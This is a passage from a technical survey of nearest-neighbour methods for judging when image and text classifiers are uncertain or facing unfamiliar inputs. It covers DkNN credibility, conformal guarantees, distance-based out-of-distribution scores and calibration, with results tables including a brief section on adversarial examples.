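DkNN predicts "3" with confidence 0.99 and credibility 0.40. The confidence is high because every other label would be very unusual for an image with these neighbours. The credibility is lower because only 40 of the 100 calibration examples have at least two disagreeing neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on a large majority of inputs, so they focus on credibility.

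The nonconformity score for label j is the total number of neighbours minus those with label j, so the predicted label is the most common one among all the neighbours, apart from ties. Its share of the neighbours, which is the label agreement pooled over the layers, is 13/15 = 0.87 here. With a fixed calibration set, a higher share never lowers credibility. Credibility therefore ranks inputs in the same order as pooled label agreement, except that it may give different shares the same value. Papernot and McDaniel do not spell out this consequence of their formulas. Calibration changes the scale but has almost no effect on the AUROC. If only three of the 100 calibration scores had been 2 or more, the same 15 neighbours would have given a credibility of 0.03.

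The pooled count doesn't show which layer the disagreement comes from. Like label agreement at a single layer, it also doesn't show how far away the neighbours are.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

The comparison with held-out examples comes from conformal prediction, which produces the label sets that Kaur and colleagues tried to improve. To form such a set, one chooses an error rate ε and keeps every label whose p-value exceeds ε. In the example, ε = 0.05 keeps only "3", and ε = 0.40 keeps nothing. Credibility is the smallest ε at which the set is empty, a definition that *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still uses.

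The guarantee assumes that a new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples. The input's score with its true label is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all the scores. The chance that this score is among the largest fraction ε, which would make the true label's p-value ε or less, is therefore at most about ε. Credibility is the largest p-value of any label, so it can't be smaller than the true label's. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, state that credibility is at most ε with a probability of at most ε.

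The word "about" is needed for DkNN because the exact formula counts the new input among the examples. In the worked case this gives 41/101 = 0.406 for "3" and 2/101 = 0.020 for "8". The correction is small when there are many calibration examples, but it prevents a p-value of exactly zero. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets a user might have drawn. A user has only one, and an unlucky draw can make the p-values too small for every later input.

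The guarantee limits false alarms on ordinary inputs. It does not ensure that unfamiliar inputs get low credibility or that predictions are correct. A misclassified image surrounded by examples of the wrong class can have a credibility of 1.

A credibility of 0.40 means that 40% of the calibration examples have at least as much disagreement as the input, not that the prediction has a 40% chance of being correct. If no scores tie, the true label's p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over ordinary inputs, so it averages one half however accurate the classifier is. Ties, and wrong labels with larger p-values than the true label, can only raise the average credibility above one half. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt DkNN for MNIST and measured a mean credibility of 0.66 on ordinary test images, although 98.8% of the predictions were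 correct. Converting credibility into a probability of being correct takes a further step with labelled data.

Gammerman and Vovk recommend reading confidence and credibility together, and would trust a prediction if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is not below about 5%. In one of their examples, a handwritten 6 gets the prediction "4" with a confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%. Every label other than "4" looks implausible, but so does "4", which suggests that the image is unlike the training examples. They expect the same pattern when a letter appears among digits. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) describes a milder case, a prediction of a flower's species from its measurements with 96% confidence but only 8% credibility.

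Conformal prediction can use distances instead of label counts. Gammerman and Vovk suggest a nonconformity score that divides the sum of the k shortest distances to examples of the candidate class by the sum of the k shortest distances to examples of other classes. With k = 1, this score is the reciprocal of the trust score, without the cleaning step, and predates it by ten years. Papernot and McDaniel chose counts, which are simpler and easier to add up across layers whose distances have different scales.

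### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The networks were small, with three convolutional layers (which apply the same filters across the whole image) and one or two further layers. After a search over settings, they chose k = 75 neighbours per layer, so 300 neighbours vote on a digit and 375 on a traffic sign. The calibration sets contained 750 images for the two digit data sets and 850 for the traffic signs.

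Replacing the softmax with the neighbours' vote hardly changed accuracy. It went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB. This similarity in overall accuracy is a precondition for using the vote as a check.

On ordinary test images, softmax confidence was better calibrated than credibility. Papernot and McDaniel defend credibility because it uses the whole range from 0 to 1, whereas softmax confidence is almost always above 0.8. But credibility is a p-value, and p-values spread over that range by construction, so the spread alone does not show that credibility carries more information. A more useful result is that images can reveal labelling errors when DkNN gives them high credibility but a label different from the official one. The examples Papernot and McDaniel show from MNIST and SVHN have wrong or debatable official labels, such as a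 4 labelled "9". They found no such errors in GTSRB.

For unfamiliar inputs, they used NotMNIST (letters in computer fonts), CIFAR-10 and digits rotated by 45 degrees.

| Network trained on | Images shown | Mean softmax confidence | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | rotated MNIST | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | rotated SVHN | 33% | 18% |

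Papernot and McDaniel conclude that credibility is better calibrated than softmax confidence on such inputs. These averages cannot show that credibility better separates such inputs from familiar ones, because the two scores have different scales. Dividing every softmax confidence by five would also produce low averages, without changing the order of the images. Credibility is lower on familiar images too. Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022) measured a mean of 0.45 on ordinary SVHN images, against 0.92 for the softmax, in *p-DkNN*, a follow-up that Papernot co-wrote.

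A fair way to compare two scores is to set a threshold for each so that both accept the same share of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar images each accepts. Dziedzic and colleagues did this, adding FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Their thresholds accepted about 96% of familiar images for MNIST, 91% for FashionMNIST and 90% for the other two datasets. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted, so lower is better. The last column shows their own method, which tests distances instead of counting labels.

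| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | DkNN | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 20.0% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 6.8% | 30.0% | 17.0% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 77.4% | 41.4% | 40.5% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 74.8% | 44.1% | 16.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 32.2% | 37.5% |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 54.5% | 33.0% | 36.2% |
| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | 16.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
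| GTSRB | SVHN | 21.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |

DkNN's apparent advantage on NotMNIST, 6% against 33%, becomes a slight disadvantage, but its advantage on SVHN is real. Overall, DkNN did better where the softmax accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images and worse where the softmax already rejected most of them. Average softmax confidence also varies a lot between studies. Dziedzic and colleagues, who describe the same architecture, report 0.94 on NotMNIST, whereas Papernot and McDaniel reported 0.33.

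Their thresholds also allow a check of the conformal guarantee, under which the share of familiar images rejected should not exceed the threshold. On MNIST, a credibility threshold of 0.05 rejected 4.4% of familiar images, which is within the limit. On SVHN a threshold of 0.08 rejected 10.8%, and on GTSRB a threshold of 0.04 rejected 10.0%, two and a half times the permitted share. The mean credibility on SVHN and GTSRB was also below one half, by more than chance would explain with several hundred calibration images. Perhaps the calibration images differed systematically from the test images, or the code departed from the formula. Either way, a user would do well to check the false-alarm rate on fresh data.

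### Deliberately altered images

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier fail. Papernot and McDaniel hoped that DkNN would detect such changes, because to fool it, an altered image has to end up among examples of the wrong class at every layer, not just the last. They tested DkNN on images altered by three standard methods. FGSM changes all pixels in one step, BIM takes many small steps, and CW searches for a very small change that is just enough to cause an error. The table gives the accuracy on the altered images.

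| Data set | Method | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | CW | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | CW | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | CW | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN recovers some correct labels because the early layers still place an altered image near its original class. Suppose someone alters the "3" from the earlier example so that the network outputs "8". At the first layer all five neighbours are still labelled "3", at the second three are labelled "3" and two "8", and at the third all five are labelled "8". In total, eight neighbours are labelled "3" and seven "8", so DkNN still predicts "3". The nonconformity score is now 7, and if only four of the 100 calibration scores are 7 or higher, the credibility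 is 0.04, which is low enough to signal that something is wrong.

The CW images, which are changed the least, behave much like this favourable case, but most BIM images have neighbours that also carry the wrong label. Papernot and McDaniel report that most altered traffic signs had a credibility below 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would also reject a large share of ordinary traffic signs, whose mean credibility was only 0.46 according to Dziedzic and colleagues.

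At matched acceptance rates, DkNN's protection against altered images looks weak. Dziedzic and colleagues altered images with PGD, a close relative of BIM. DkNN accepted 64.6% of the altered images on MNIST, 85.0% on GTSRB and 94.6% on SVHN, where it had accepted 89.2% of the ordinary images. At most 3% of its predictions on the accepted altered images were correct. DkNN did better than the softmax, which accepted practically all of the altered images, but on two of the three data sets the difference would help a user little.

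These images were designed to fool only the network. Papernot and McDaniel also tested images altered to fool DkNN, by making their first-layer representations resemble that of an image from another class. This changed DkNN's prediction for 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images. They argue that the successful images had become ambiguous or clearly showed the new digit, in which case the new label is arguably not a mistake. This is plausible for the examples they print, but it rests on their own reading of those examples rather than on a test with human viewers.

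Sitawarin and Wagner later found that DkNN remained vulnerable to small changes to an image, and that credibility could not be used to flag the altered images without significantly reducing accuracy on clean ones. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, object that an altered image defeats the method only if it also gets a high credibility, and that many images in that study did not. They do not claim to have made the underlying network robust.

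### Neighbours as explanations

Unlike a softmax confidence, a neighbour-based score comes with a list of training examples that a person can look at. Papernot and McDaniel examined the neighbours of a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a widely used ImageNet network classifies as "basketball". Stock and Cissé had found this error and discussed it as a case of bias related to skin colour.

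For a photograph that included a football, Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten training images of the predicted class that were closest at the last hidden layer. These images showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball of similar colour in the air. When the researchers cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images of that class showed white tennis players dressed in white on green lawns, with one arm raised. The researchers conjectured that the ball contributed to the first prediction, perhaps along with skin colour.

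The neighbours suggested a hypothesis, and the crop provided some evidence for it. The neighbours alone could not have confirmed it, because images that are alike in skin colour, pose, clothing and background do not show which similarity the network relies on. The search also covered only the predicted class, so it could not have shown whether examples of other classes were closer.

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, used DkNN to find which words in a text matter to a prediction. A common method removes one word at a time and records how much the softmax confidence drops. They instead recorded the drop in conformity, their term for pooled label agreement. They tested two kinds of network on five single-sentence tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, using 75 neighbours per layer. Switching from softmax to DkNN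 lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues tested label agreement on film reviews averaging 20 words. Measuring how agreement changed when words were removed marked an average of 3.7 words per review as important, compared with 5.8 for softmax confidence and 5.3 for a gradient-based method. A shorter list is not necessarily more accurate, so a second test is more informative. They inserted "terribly" before words of praise in 66 positive examples, as in "terribly impressive", and ranked the words from most negative influence (1) to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.7 with softmax confidence, although the word only strengthens the praise, and 7.9 with label agreement.

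Label agreement also misses relevant words when they are redundant. If a review expresses the same opinion in four ways, removing one of them leaves the neighbours' labels unchanged, so no word appears important. The measure counts labels, and small shifts of the representation don't change the count. This probably explains both this weakness and the measure's strength, which is that it filters out irrelevant words.

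The method also uncovered shortcuts in a data set of sentence pairs, where the network has to decide whether one sentence contradicts the other. Certain words in this data set go with certain answers because of how people wrote the examples. The method ranked "nobody" as the most important word every time it appeared in a contradicting sentence. Ranking by softmax confidence often placed such words only fifth or sixth.

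### Testing distances instead of counting labels

Dziedzic and colleagues criticise DkNN's estimate of uncertainty as "not statistically well-founded". Their alternative, p-DkNN, uses the neighbours' distances as well as their labels. At each layer it finds the k nearest examples in a separate validation set and groups their distances by class. A first test checks whether the average distances differ between classes. If they do, t-tests compare the classes in pairs. A small p-value is evidence that one class is closer than another, so small p-values support a prediction in p-DkNN, whereas large ones do in DkNN.

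The method then averages the p-values over the layers and doubles the result. The doubling keeps the average valid even though the layers depend on each other. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 average 0.03, so the combined value is 0.06, which is not significant at the usual level of 0.05. A similar step combines the comparisons with the rival classes. p-DkNN abstains if no class reaches significance, or if the input lies too far outside the convex hull of the predicted class, the smallest convex region containing all of that class's stored examples.

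This last check addresses inputs whose neighbours all share a label but are far away. Dziedzic and colleagues demonstrated it with a small network trained on three clusters of points in a plane. They set every method to accept 96.5% of familiar points, then tested the methods on three new groups of points.

| New points | Softmax | DkNN | Trust score | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| far beyond one cluster | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
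| in the gap between clusters | 91.5% | 99.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| across the border of two clusters | 49.6% | 75.1% | 53.3% | 49.8% |

The first two groups are unfamiliar, so a method should reject them. For the third, Dziedzic and colleagues consider accepting half the points ideal. DkNN accepted all the distant points, as the softmax did, and DkNN also rejected almost nothing in the gap, where one might expect mixed labels. The trust score did well on the distant points because its ratio of distances falls towards 1 as a point moves away. All of p-DkNN's rejections among the distant points came from the convex-hull check.

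Results on real images were less clear-cut. At matched acceptance rates, p-DkNN accepted fewer unfamiliar images than DkNN in six of the eight pairs, but more in both SVHN pairs. In a separate comparison, p-DkNN did as well as DkNN for an SVHN network shown CIFAR-10, and slightly worse for a CIFAR-10 network shown SVHN. The trust score, which had worked very well on two-dimensional data, did worse than both.

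The claim to a firmer statistical basis also needs qualification. DkNN's credibility has a guarantee for ordinary inputs, provided the calibration data match those inputs. The t-tests in p-DkNN treat the distances as ordinary samples from each class, although the program selected them for being the smallest. For the matched comparison, Dziedzic and colleagues used a version that left out the first test, the correction for multiple tests and the convex-hull check, and took its neighbours from the training set. They relaxed the procedure because a strict version could reject 10% of ordinary MNIST images, on which the network is about 99% accurate.

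### What early and late layers contribute

DkNN gives every layer the same weight. Dziedzic and colleagues found that they had to favour the last layer, with a weight of 0.94 on MNIST, 0.81 on SVHN and 0.70 on FashionMNIST and GTSRB. They cite earlier measurements showing that examples of different classes remain thoroughly mixed at every layer except the last. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, spreading most of the weight over several of the final layers worked better.

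Papernot and McDaniel found that the number of distinct labels among the 75 neighbours fell from the first layer to the last, for both ordinary and altered images. Altered images had more distinct labels among their neighbours in the early layers than ordinary ones did, so early disagreement can be a sign of tampering, but it is also common among normal inputs that are difficult. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) builds a nearest-neighbour classifier at successive layers and looks for the depth at which the network's final prediction is effectively settled. Easy examples reach that point after a few layers, and difficult ones need more.

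The total number of disagreeing neighbours doesn't show how agreement changes from layer to layer. For example, a difficult but untouched image might have 2, 4 and 5 agreeing neighbours out of five at three successive layers, while an altered image has 5, 4 and 2. Both have four disagreeing neighbours in total, so they have the same credibility, but the evidence for the predicted class grows through the network for the untouched image and weakens for the altered one. Reporting the count for each layer would preserve this difference.

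The network computes its class scores directly from the penultimate layer, so neighbours there tend to share whatever label the network predicts, even when it is wrong. Their agreement is therefore a less independent check on the prediction than agreement in earlier layers. In *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, Wang, Chen and Hero (2021) found a related trade-off in DkNN between accuracy and robustness to altered images, which grew sharply towards the deeper layers. They reduced it by training the network on altered images and including such images among the stored neighbours, which made DkNN more robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

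## What does distance alone say when the labels are ignored?

Most of the scores described so far fail to flag an input whose neighbours all carry the predicted label but lie far away. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ignore the labels and score an input only by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data. They proposed this score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, not for finding errors.

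### From a representation to a decision

The method works on a finished network. A program runs every training image through it once, takes the penultimate representation, divides it by its own length and stores the result. For each new input, it then

1. computes the representation and scales it to length one
2. measures the Euclidean distance to every stored vector
3. takes the k-th smallest distance, r
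4. accepts the input as familiar if r is no larger than a threshold

The threshold depends only on familiar data, so users don't have to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like. They typically choose it so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. For example, if the 950th smallest r among 1,000 held-out familiar images is 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. An input with r = 0.58 then passes, and one with r = 0.80 does not.

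*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold from k-th neighbour distances within the reference set. This avoids the need for held-out data, but a network may pack its training examples more tightly than new ones. If so, the threshold would reject familiar inputs more often than intended.

### From distance to density

Vectors of length one lie on the surface of a sphere. If a representation has m entries, that surface has m − 1 dimensions, and the density estimate from the first section becomes

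p(x) ≈ k / (n·v·r^(m−1))

where v is again a constant. A threshold on r is therefore also a threshold on the estimated density.

Sun and colleagues connect this to the best possible decision. Suppose a fraction ε of inputs is unfamiliar, and write p_in and p_out for the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Bayes' rule gives

P(familiar | x) = (1 − ε)·p_in(x) / [(1 − ε)·p_in(x) + ε·p_out(x)]

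They assume that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the region where familiar ones are sparse. Then p_out is constant there, the probability that an input is familiar rises with p_in, and a cut-off on that probability is equivalent to a cut-off on r. If ε = 0.1 and p_out = 1, for example, an input is more likely familiar than not once p_in exceeds 0.11. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, but real unseen classes are not spread evenly, and some lie right next to training data.

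The density estimate is also crude. The bound on its average error that Sun and colleagues cite contains the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)). With k = 50 neighbours, n = 50,000 examples and m = 512 entries, this term is 0.987, compared with 0.03 on a two-dimensional surface (m = 3). The estimate may be more accurate if the representations occupy far fewer dimensions than they have entries. But with 512 entries, increasing r by 1% divides the estimated density by about 160, so r is more useful for ranking inputs than for calculating actual densities.

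### What unit length discards

Scaling every representation to the same length leaves only differences in direction. On ImageNet, the method wrongly accepted nearly all unfamiliar images without scaling, and scaling cut that share by 61 percentage points. Sun and colleagues explain that familiar images had longer representations than unfamiliar ones, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

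Suppose a familiar input has length 20, and its k-th neighbour has the same length and lies at an angle of 30 degrees to it. The distance between them is 10.4. An unfamiliar input of length 2, whose k-th neighbour has length 10 and lies at 60 degrees, is closer to its neighbour, at 9.2. If every vector is scaled to length 1, the distances become 0.52 and 1.00, and the familiar input is closer.

In such a network, a short representation is a sign that the input is unfamiliar, and scaling removes that sign. But Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found other networks in which length varied strongly between and within familiar classes, so it was a poor guide to familiarity.

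### Contrastive training, k and the size of the reference set

Sun and colleagues tested a network with 512-entry representations on CIFAR-10, using k = 50, and one with 2,048-entry representations on ImageNet, using k = 1,000. The unfamiliar images included house numbers, textures and scenes for CIFAR-10, and plants, scenes and textures for ImageNet. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted when 95% of familiar ones are accepted, so lower is better.

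| Data set | Training | Softmax | Mahalanobis | k-th neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 57.7% | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | contrastive | – | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 67.0% | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet | contrastive | – | 63.2% | 38.5% |

Contrastive training here uses a loss much like Mandelbaum and Weinshall's pairwise loss. It helped considerably, but the contrastive networks were also more accurate (79.1% against 75.1% on ImageNet), and the CIFAR-10 one trained for five times as many passes through the data. Higher accuracy probably doesn't explain the benefit. In Müller and Hein's tests, a contrastive ImageNet network was less accurate than an ordinary one of the same architecture, yet with the k-th neighbour distance it wrongly accepted 47.0% of unfamiliar images, against 67.8% for the ordinary one. The benefit also varied with the images.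 In the results of Sun and colleagues, the share wrongly accepted fell from 59.8% to 30.2% on plants but rose from 10.9% to 15.6% on textures.

The best k depended on the size of the reference set. It was 1,000 with all of ImageNet stored and 10 with a random 1%. In both cases k is the same fraction of the stored images, so the distance from an input to its k-th neighbour should be roughly the same. Storing only 1% hardly affected detection (39.2% wrongly accepted instead of 38.5%) and cut the time per image from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds. Averaging the distances to all k neighbours worked about as well as using the k-th alone.

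ImageNet has about 1,000 training images per class. With a k of 1,000, the score therefore reflects an input's position relative to a group of images about as large as a class, not just its closest neighbours.

### Fitting a Gaussian to each class

The Mahalanobis distance does not search for neighbours. It summarises each class c by its average representation μ_c and describes the spread of the data with one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes. The squared distance from x to class c is

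d_c(x) = (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

and the score is the smallest d_c over all classes. The matrix stretches directions in which classes are narrow and shrinks those in which they are wide. If a class has its centre at the origin, a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie at Euclidean distance 2. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 16.

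For ImageNet, with representations of 2,048 entries each, this summary takes about 6 million numbers, while storing every training representation takes over two billion. But it assumes that each class has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that all classes have the same spread. Sun and colleagues found that the representations of individual classes failed a statistical test for the Gaussian shape.

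Müller and Hein traced many of the method's failures to the length of the representations. In one ImageNet network, inputs with short representations were scored as familiar even when they were not. The familiar images that the method rejected came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes, whereas with a good fit they would have come from nearly all of them. Müller and Hein's revised method, Mahalanobis++, scales every representation to length one, as Sun and colleagues do. This raised the number of classes to 728 and improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

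Their comparison covers 44 ImageNet networks and reverses the earlier ranking. On average, softmax confidence wrongly accepted 52.7% of unfamiliar images, the k-th neighbour distance 48.9%, the original Mahalanobis distance 42.5% and the scaled version 34.9%. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score, since the k-th neighbour figure ranged from 25.8% to 77.8% across networks. On the contrastive network, scaling cut the Mahalanobis figure from 95.5% to 44.5%, close to the 47.0% for neighbours. Sun and colleagues had found neighbours 25 points ahead in a similar setting, though with partly different test images.

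Giving each class its own spread does not reliably help. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a model with full covariance matrices was the best of its kind on CIFAR-10 but did surprisingly poorly on ImageNet, perhaps because of the high dimension.

### Unseen classes near to and far from the training classes

Recent benchmarks separate unseen classes that resemble the training classes from those that clearly do not. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) averages results over three ImageNet networks. The table gives the AUROC for ranking familiar images above unfamiliar ones.

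| Unfamiliar images | Group | Softmax | k-th neighbour distance | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | near | 0.708 | 0.663 | 0.645 | 0.715 |
| NINCO | near | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.780 | 0.856 |
| iNaturalist | far | 0.877 | 0.888 | 0.849 | 0.957 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.847 | 0.928 |
| Textures | far | 0.826 | 0.924 | 0.891 | 0.932 |

The k-th neighbour distance beat the softmax most clearly on textures and did worse than the softmax on SSB-Hard. *OODD* (2025) shows the same gap between near and far classes. For ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.711 on near classes and 0.902 on far ones. For a 200-class version, it was 0.816 on near classes and 0.932 on far ones.

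The two groups have no fixed boundary. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count the plant photographs from iNaturalist as near. They say distance is weak on near classes because unseen classes from the same domain stay close to the training data, and partly because some reference examples are extreme.

The method does better with fewer classes or more uniform images. On CIFAR-10, it had the highest AUROC of the 17 methods that Kim and Yoon compared (0.918), but on CIFAR-100 it was slightly behind the softmax (0.784 against 0.787). For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed grains, nuts and other small objects in an industrial sorting machine. They trained networks on some of the foods and tested them on other foods (near), on objects such as glass and stones (far) and on photographs from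 unrelated public collections (extreme). The k-th neighbour distance reached 0.843 on the near group, 0.925 on the far group and 0.963 on the extreme group, while softmax confidence reached 0.799, 0.859 and 0.810. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that controlled images with little variation give more orderly representations, which favours methods of this kind.

Those AUROC values overstate how well the method would perform on a sorting line. Krumpl and colleagues argue that throwing away 5% of good produce is usually unacceptable, so they also set the threshold to keep 99% of it.

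| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted, keeping 95% | Wrongly accepted, keeping 99% |
|---|---|---|
| near | 43.8% | 65.5% |
| far | 33.6% | 57.9% |
| extreme | 18.9% | 39.0% |

Even the best of their 22 methods, which uses activations from several layers, wrongly accepted 54.6% of the near images at the stricter setting.

### Four combinations of distance and agreement

Ignoring labels also discards information about familiarity. Kim and Yoon observed that a familiar input tends to lie close to one class and far from the others, while an unfamiliar one has no clear nearest class. Adding the variance of the class distances to Mahalanobis++ raised its average AUROC on ImageNet from 0.878 to 0.886. The variance alone reached only 0.599, so it can supplement the distance but not replace it.

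Distance and labels together give four cases. Suppose a classifier sorts wheat kernels by variety and predicts variety A for each of four inputs. The distances below are between vectors of length one, with k = 4.

| Case | Four nearest neighbours | Nearest example of another variety |
|---|---|---|
| near, agreeing | A at 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30 | 1.20 |
| near, disagreeing | A at 0.20, 0.25; B at 0.22, 0.30 | 0.22 |
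| far, agreeing | A at 1.00, 1.02, 1.05, 1.10 | 1.20 |
| far, disagreeing | A at 1.00, 1.05; B at 1.02, 1.10 | 1.02 |

The first input could be a typical kernel of variety A. Many similar kernels support the prediction, but an unfamiliar object that happened to fall in the same region of the hidden layer would look the same.

The second could be a kernel from one of two wheat varieties that look alike to anyone but an expert, as several of the 12 varieties photographed by Krumpl and colleagues do. The input is familiar, but the classes overlap, so more photographs of the same kind may not show which variety it is.

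The third could be a badly burnt kernel of variety A. Its nearest neighbours all belong to A, but none of them is similar to it, so the network is extrapolating. The prediction may be right, and labelling some burnt kernels would show whether it is. A piece of gravel could produce the same numbers.

The fourth could be a shard of glass, or an image from a broken camera. Neither the distance nor the labels support any variety.

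The scores separate these cases in different ways.

| Case | k-th neighbour distance | Label agreement | Distance score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near, agreeing | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| near, disagreeing | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| far, agreeing | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| far, disagreeing | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

The k-th neighbour distance separates near cases from far ones but cannot detect overlap between classes. Label agreement and the distance score detect overlap but cannot separate near from far. The same is true of credibility when it uses only this layer, because it then depends only on label counts. The trust score separates the well-supported prediction from the other three cases, which all get values close to 1. No single score distinguishes all four cases, but the k-th neighbour distance and label agreement together do.

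### Why low density does not mean error

Treating a large distance as a sign of error assumes that predictions are probably wrong where examples are sparse. This assumption can fail. By Bayes' rule, if the density of every class at x falls by a factor of a thousand, the total density falls by the same factor and the class probabilities stay the same.

For example, suppose the densities of classes A and B, each multiplied by its class's frequency, are 0.0099 and 0.0001 at one point, and 5.5 and 4.5 at another. The best possible classifier predicts A at both points. It is wrong 1% of the time at the first and 45% at the second, although the second is a thousand times denser.

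The effect on error detection can be severe. Suppose the wheat classifier sees 1,000 kernels, none from an unseen class.

| Group | Kernels | Errors | k-th neighbour distance | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typical | 780 | 10 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| common but ambiguous | 200 | 90 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| rare but distinctive | 20 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Rejecting the 20 most distant kernels removes only correct predictions, so the error rate among the rest rises from 10.0% to 10.2%. When used to detect errors, the distance to the k-th neighbour has an AUROC of 0.11, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, while label agreement has an AUROC of 0.89.

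Real networks may still make more mistakes in sparse regions, because they had fewer examples to learn from there. Whether they do must be measured on each task, because it does not follow from the density estimate. The choice of k also affects which inputs look rare. If the reference set holds 20 of the distinctive kernels in a tight group, a new kernel of that kind gets a short distance with k = 10 but a long distance with k = 50, because the fiftieth neighbour has to come from outside the group.

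## How can neighbour signals be turned into a calibrated probability?

A distance has no natural scale, so a k-th neighbour distance of 0.62 does not by itself show how often such predictions are right. Label agreement runs from 0 to 1, but it has only k + 1 possible values, and these need not match the share of correct predictions. Converting distance, label agreement or credibility into a calibrated probability requires labelled examples not used in training.

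### Fitting a score to observed accuracy

The simplest method is histogram binning. It groups held-out inputs by score and uses the share of correct predictions in each group as the confidence for new inputs with scores in the same range.

| Agreeing neighbours | Inputs | Correct | Label agreement | Binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 700 | 672 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 150 | 120 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
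| 2 | 80 | 48 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 40 | 26 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 30 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Label agreement used directly as a confidence would have a calibration error of about 0.07 here. It is slightly too high when all four neighbours agree and too low otherwise. Binning removes this error on the held-out inputs by construction, so measuring how well it works requires fresh inputs.

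Binning also gives a higher confidence to inputs with one agreeing neighbour than to those with two, probably by chance. Isotonic regression fits a confidence that never falls as the score rises, so it merges these two groups, in which 74 of 120 predictions are correct. Estimates from small groups are still unreliable. The lowest value comes from 30 inputs and has a standard error of 0.08, so another sample could easily have given 0.2 or 0.4.

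For a distance r, one can bin in the same way or fit a smooth curve. Platt scaling uses

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·r + b)))

With a = −4 and b = 5, distances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.25 give confidences of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.50. The curve has only two parameters, so fitting it takes little data. It also gives a confidence for distances larger than any in the held-out set, but that set can't be used to check whether this confidence is right.

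A map from one signal also averages over differences in accuracy that the other signal would detect. Suppose 600 of the 700 inputs with full agreement lie close to their neighbours and 588 of those are classified correctly, while the other 100 lie far away and 84 are classified correctly. The accuracies are 0.98 and 0.84, but a map from label agreement gives all 700 inputs a probability of 0.96. Binning by both signals would separate these two groups, but would leave even fewer inputs in each bin. The methods below avoid such small bins by adjusting the network's own class scores with a formula that has few parameters.

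### Rescaling the class scores by distance

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, extend temperature scaling by letting the number that divides the class scores depend on the input. Their method, density-aware calibration (DAC), computes

S(x) = w_0 + w_1·s_1 + … + w_L·s_L

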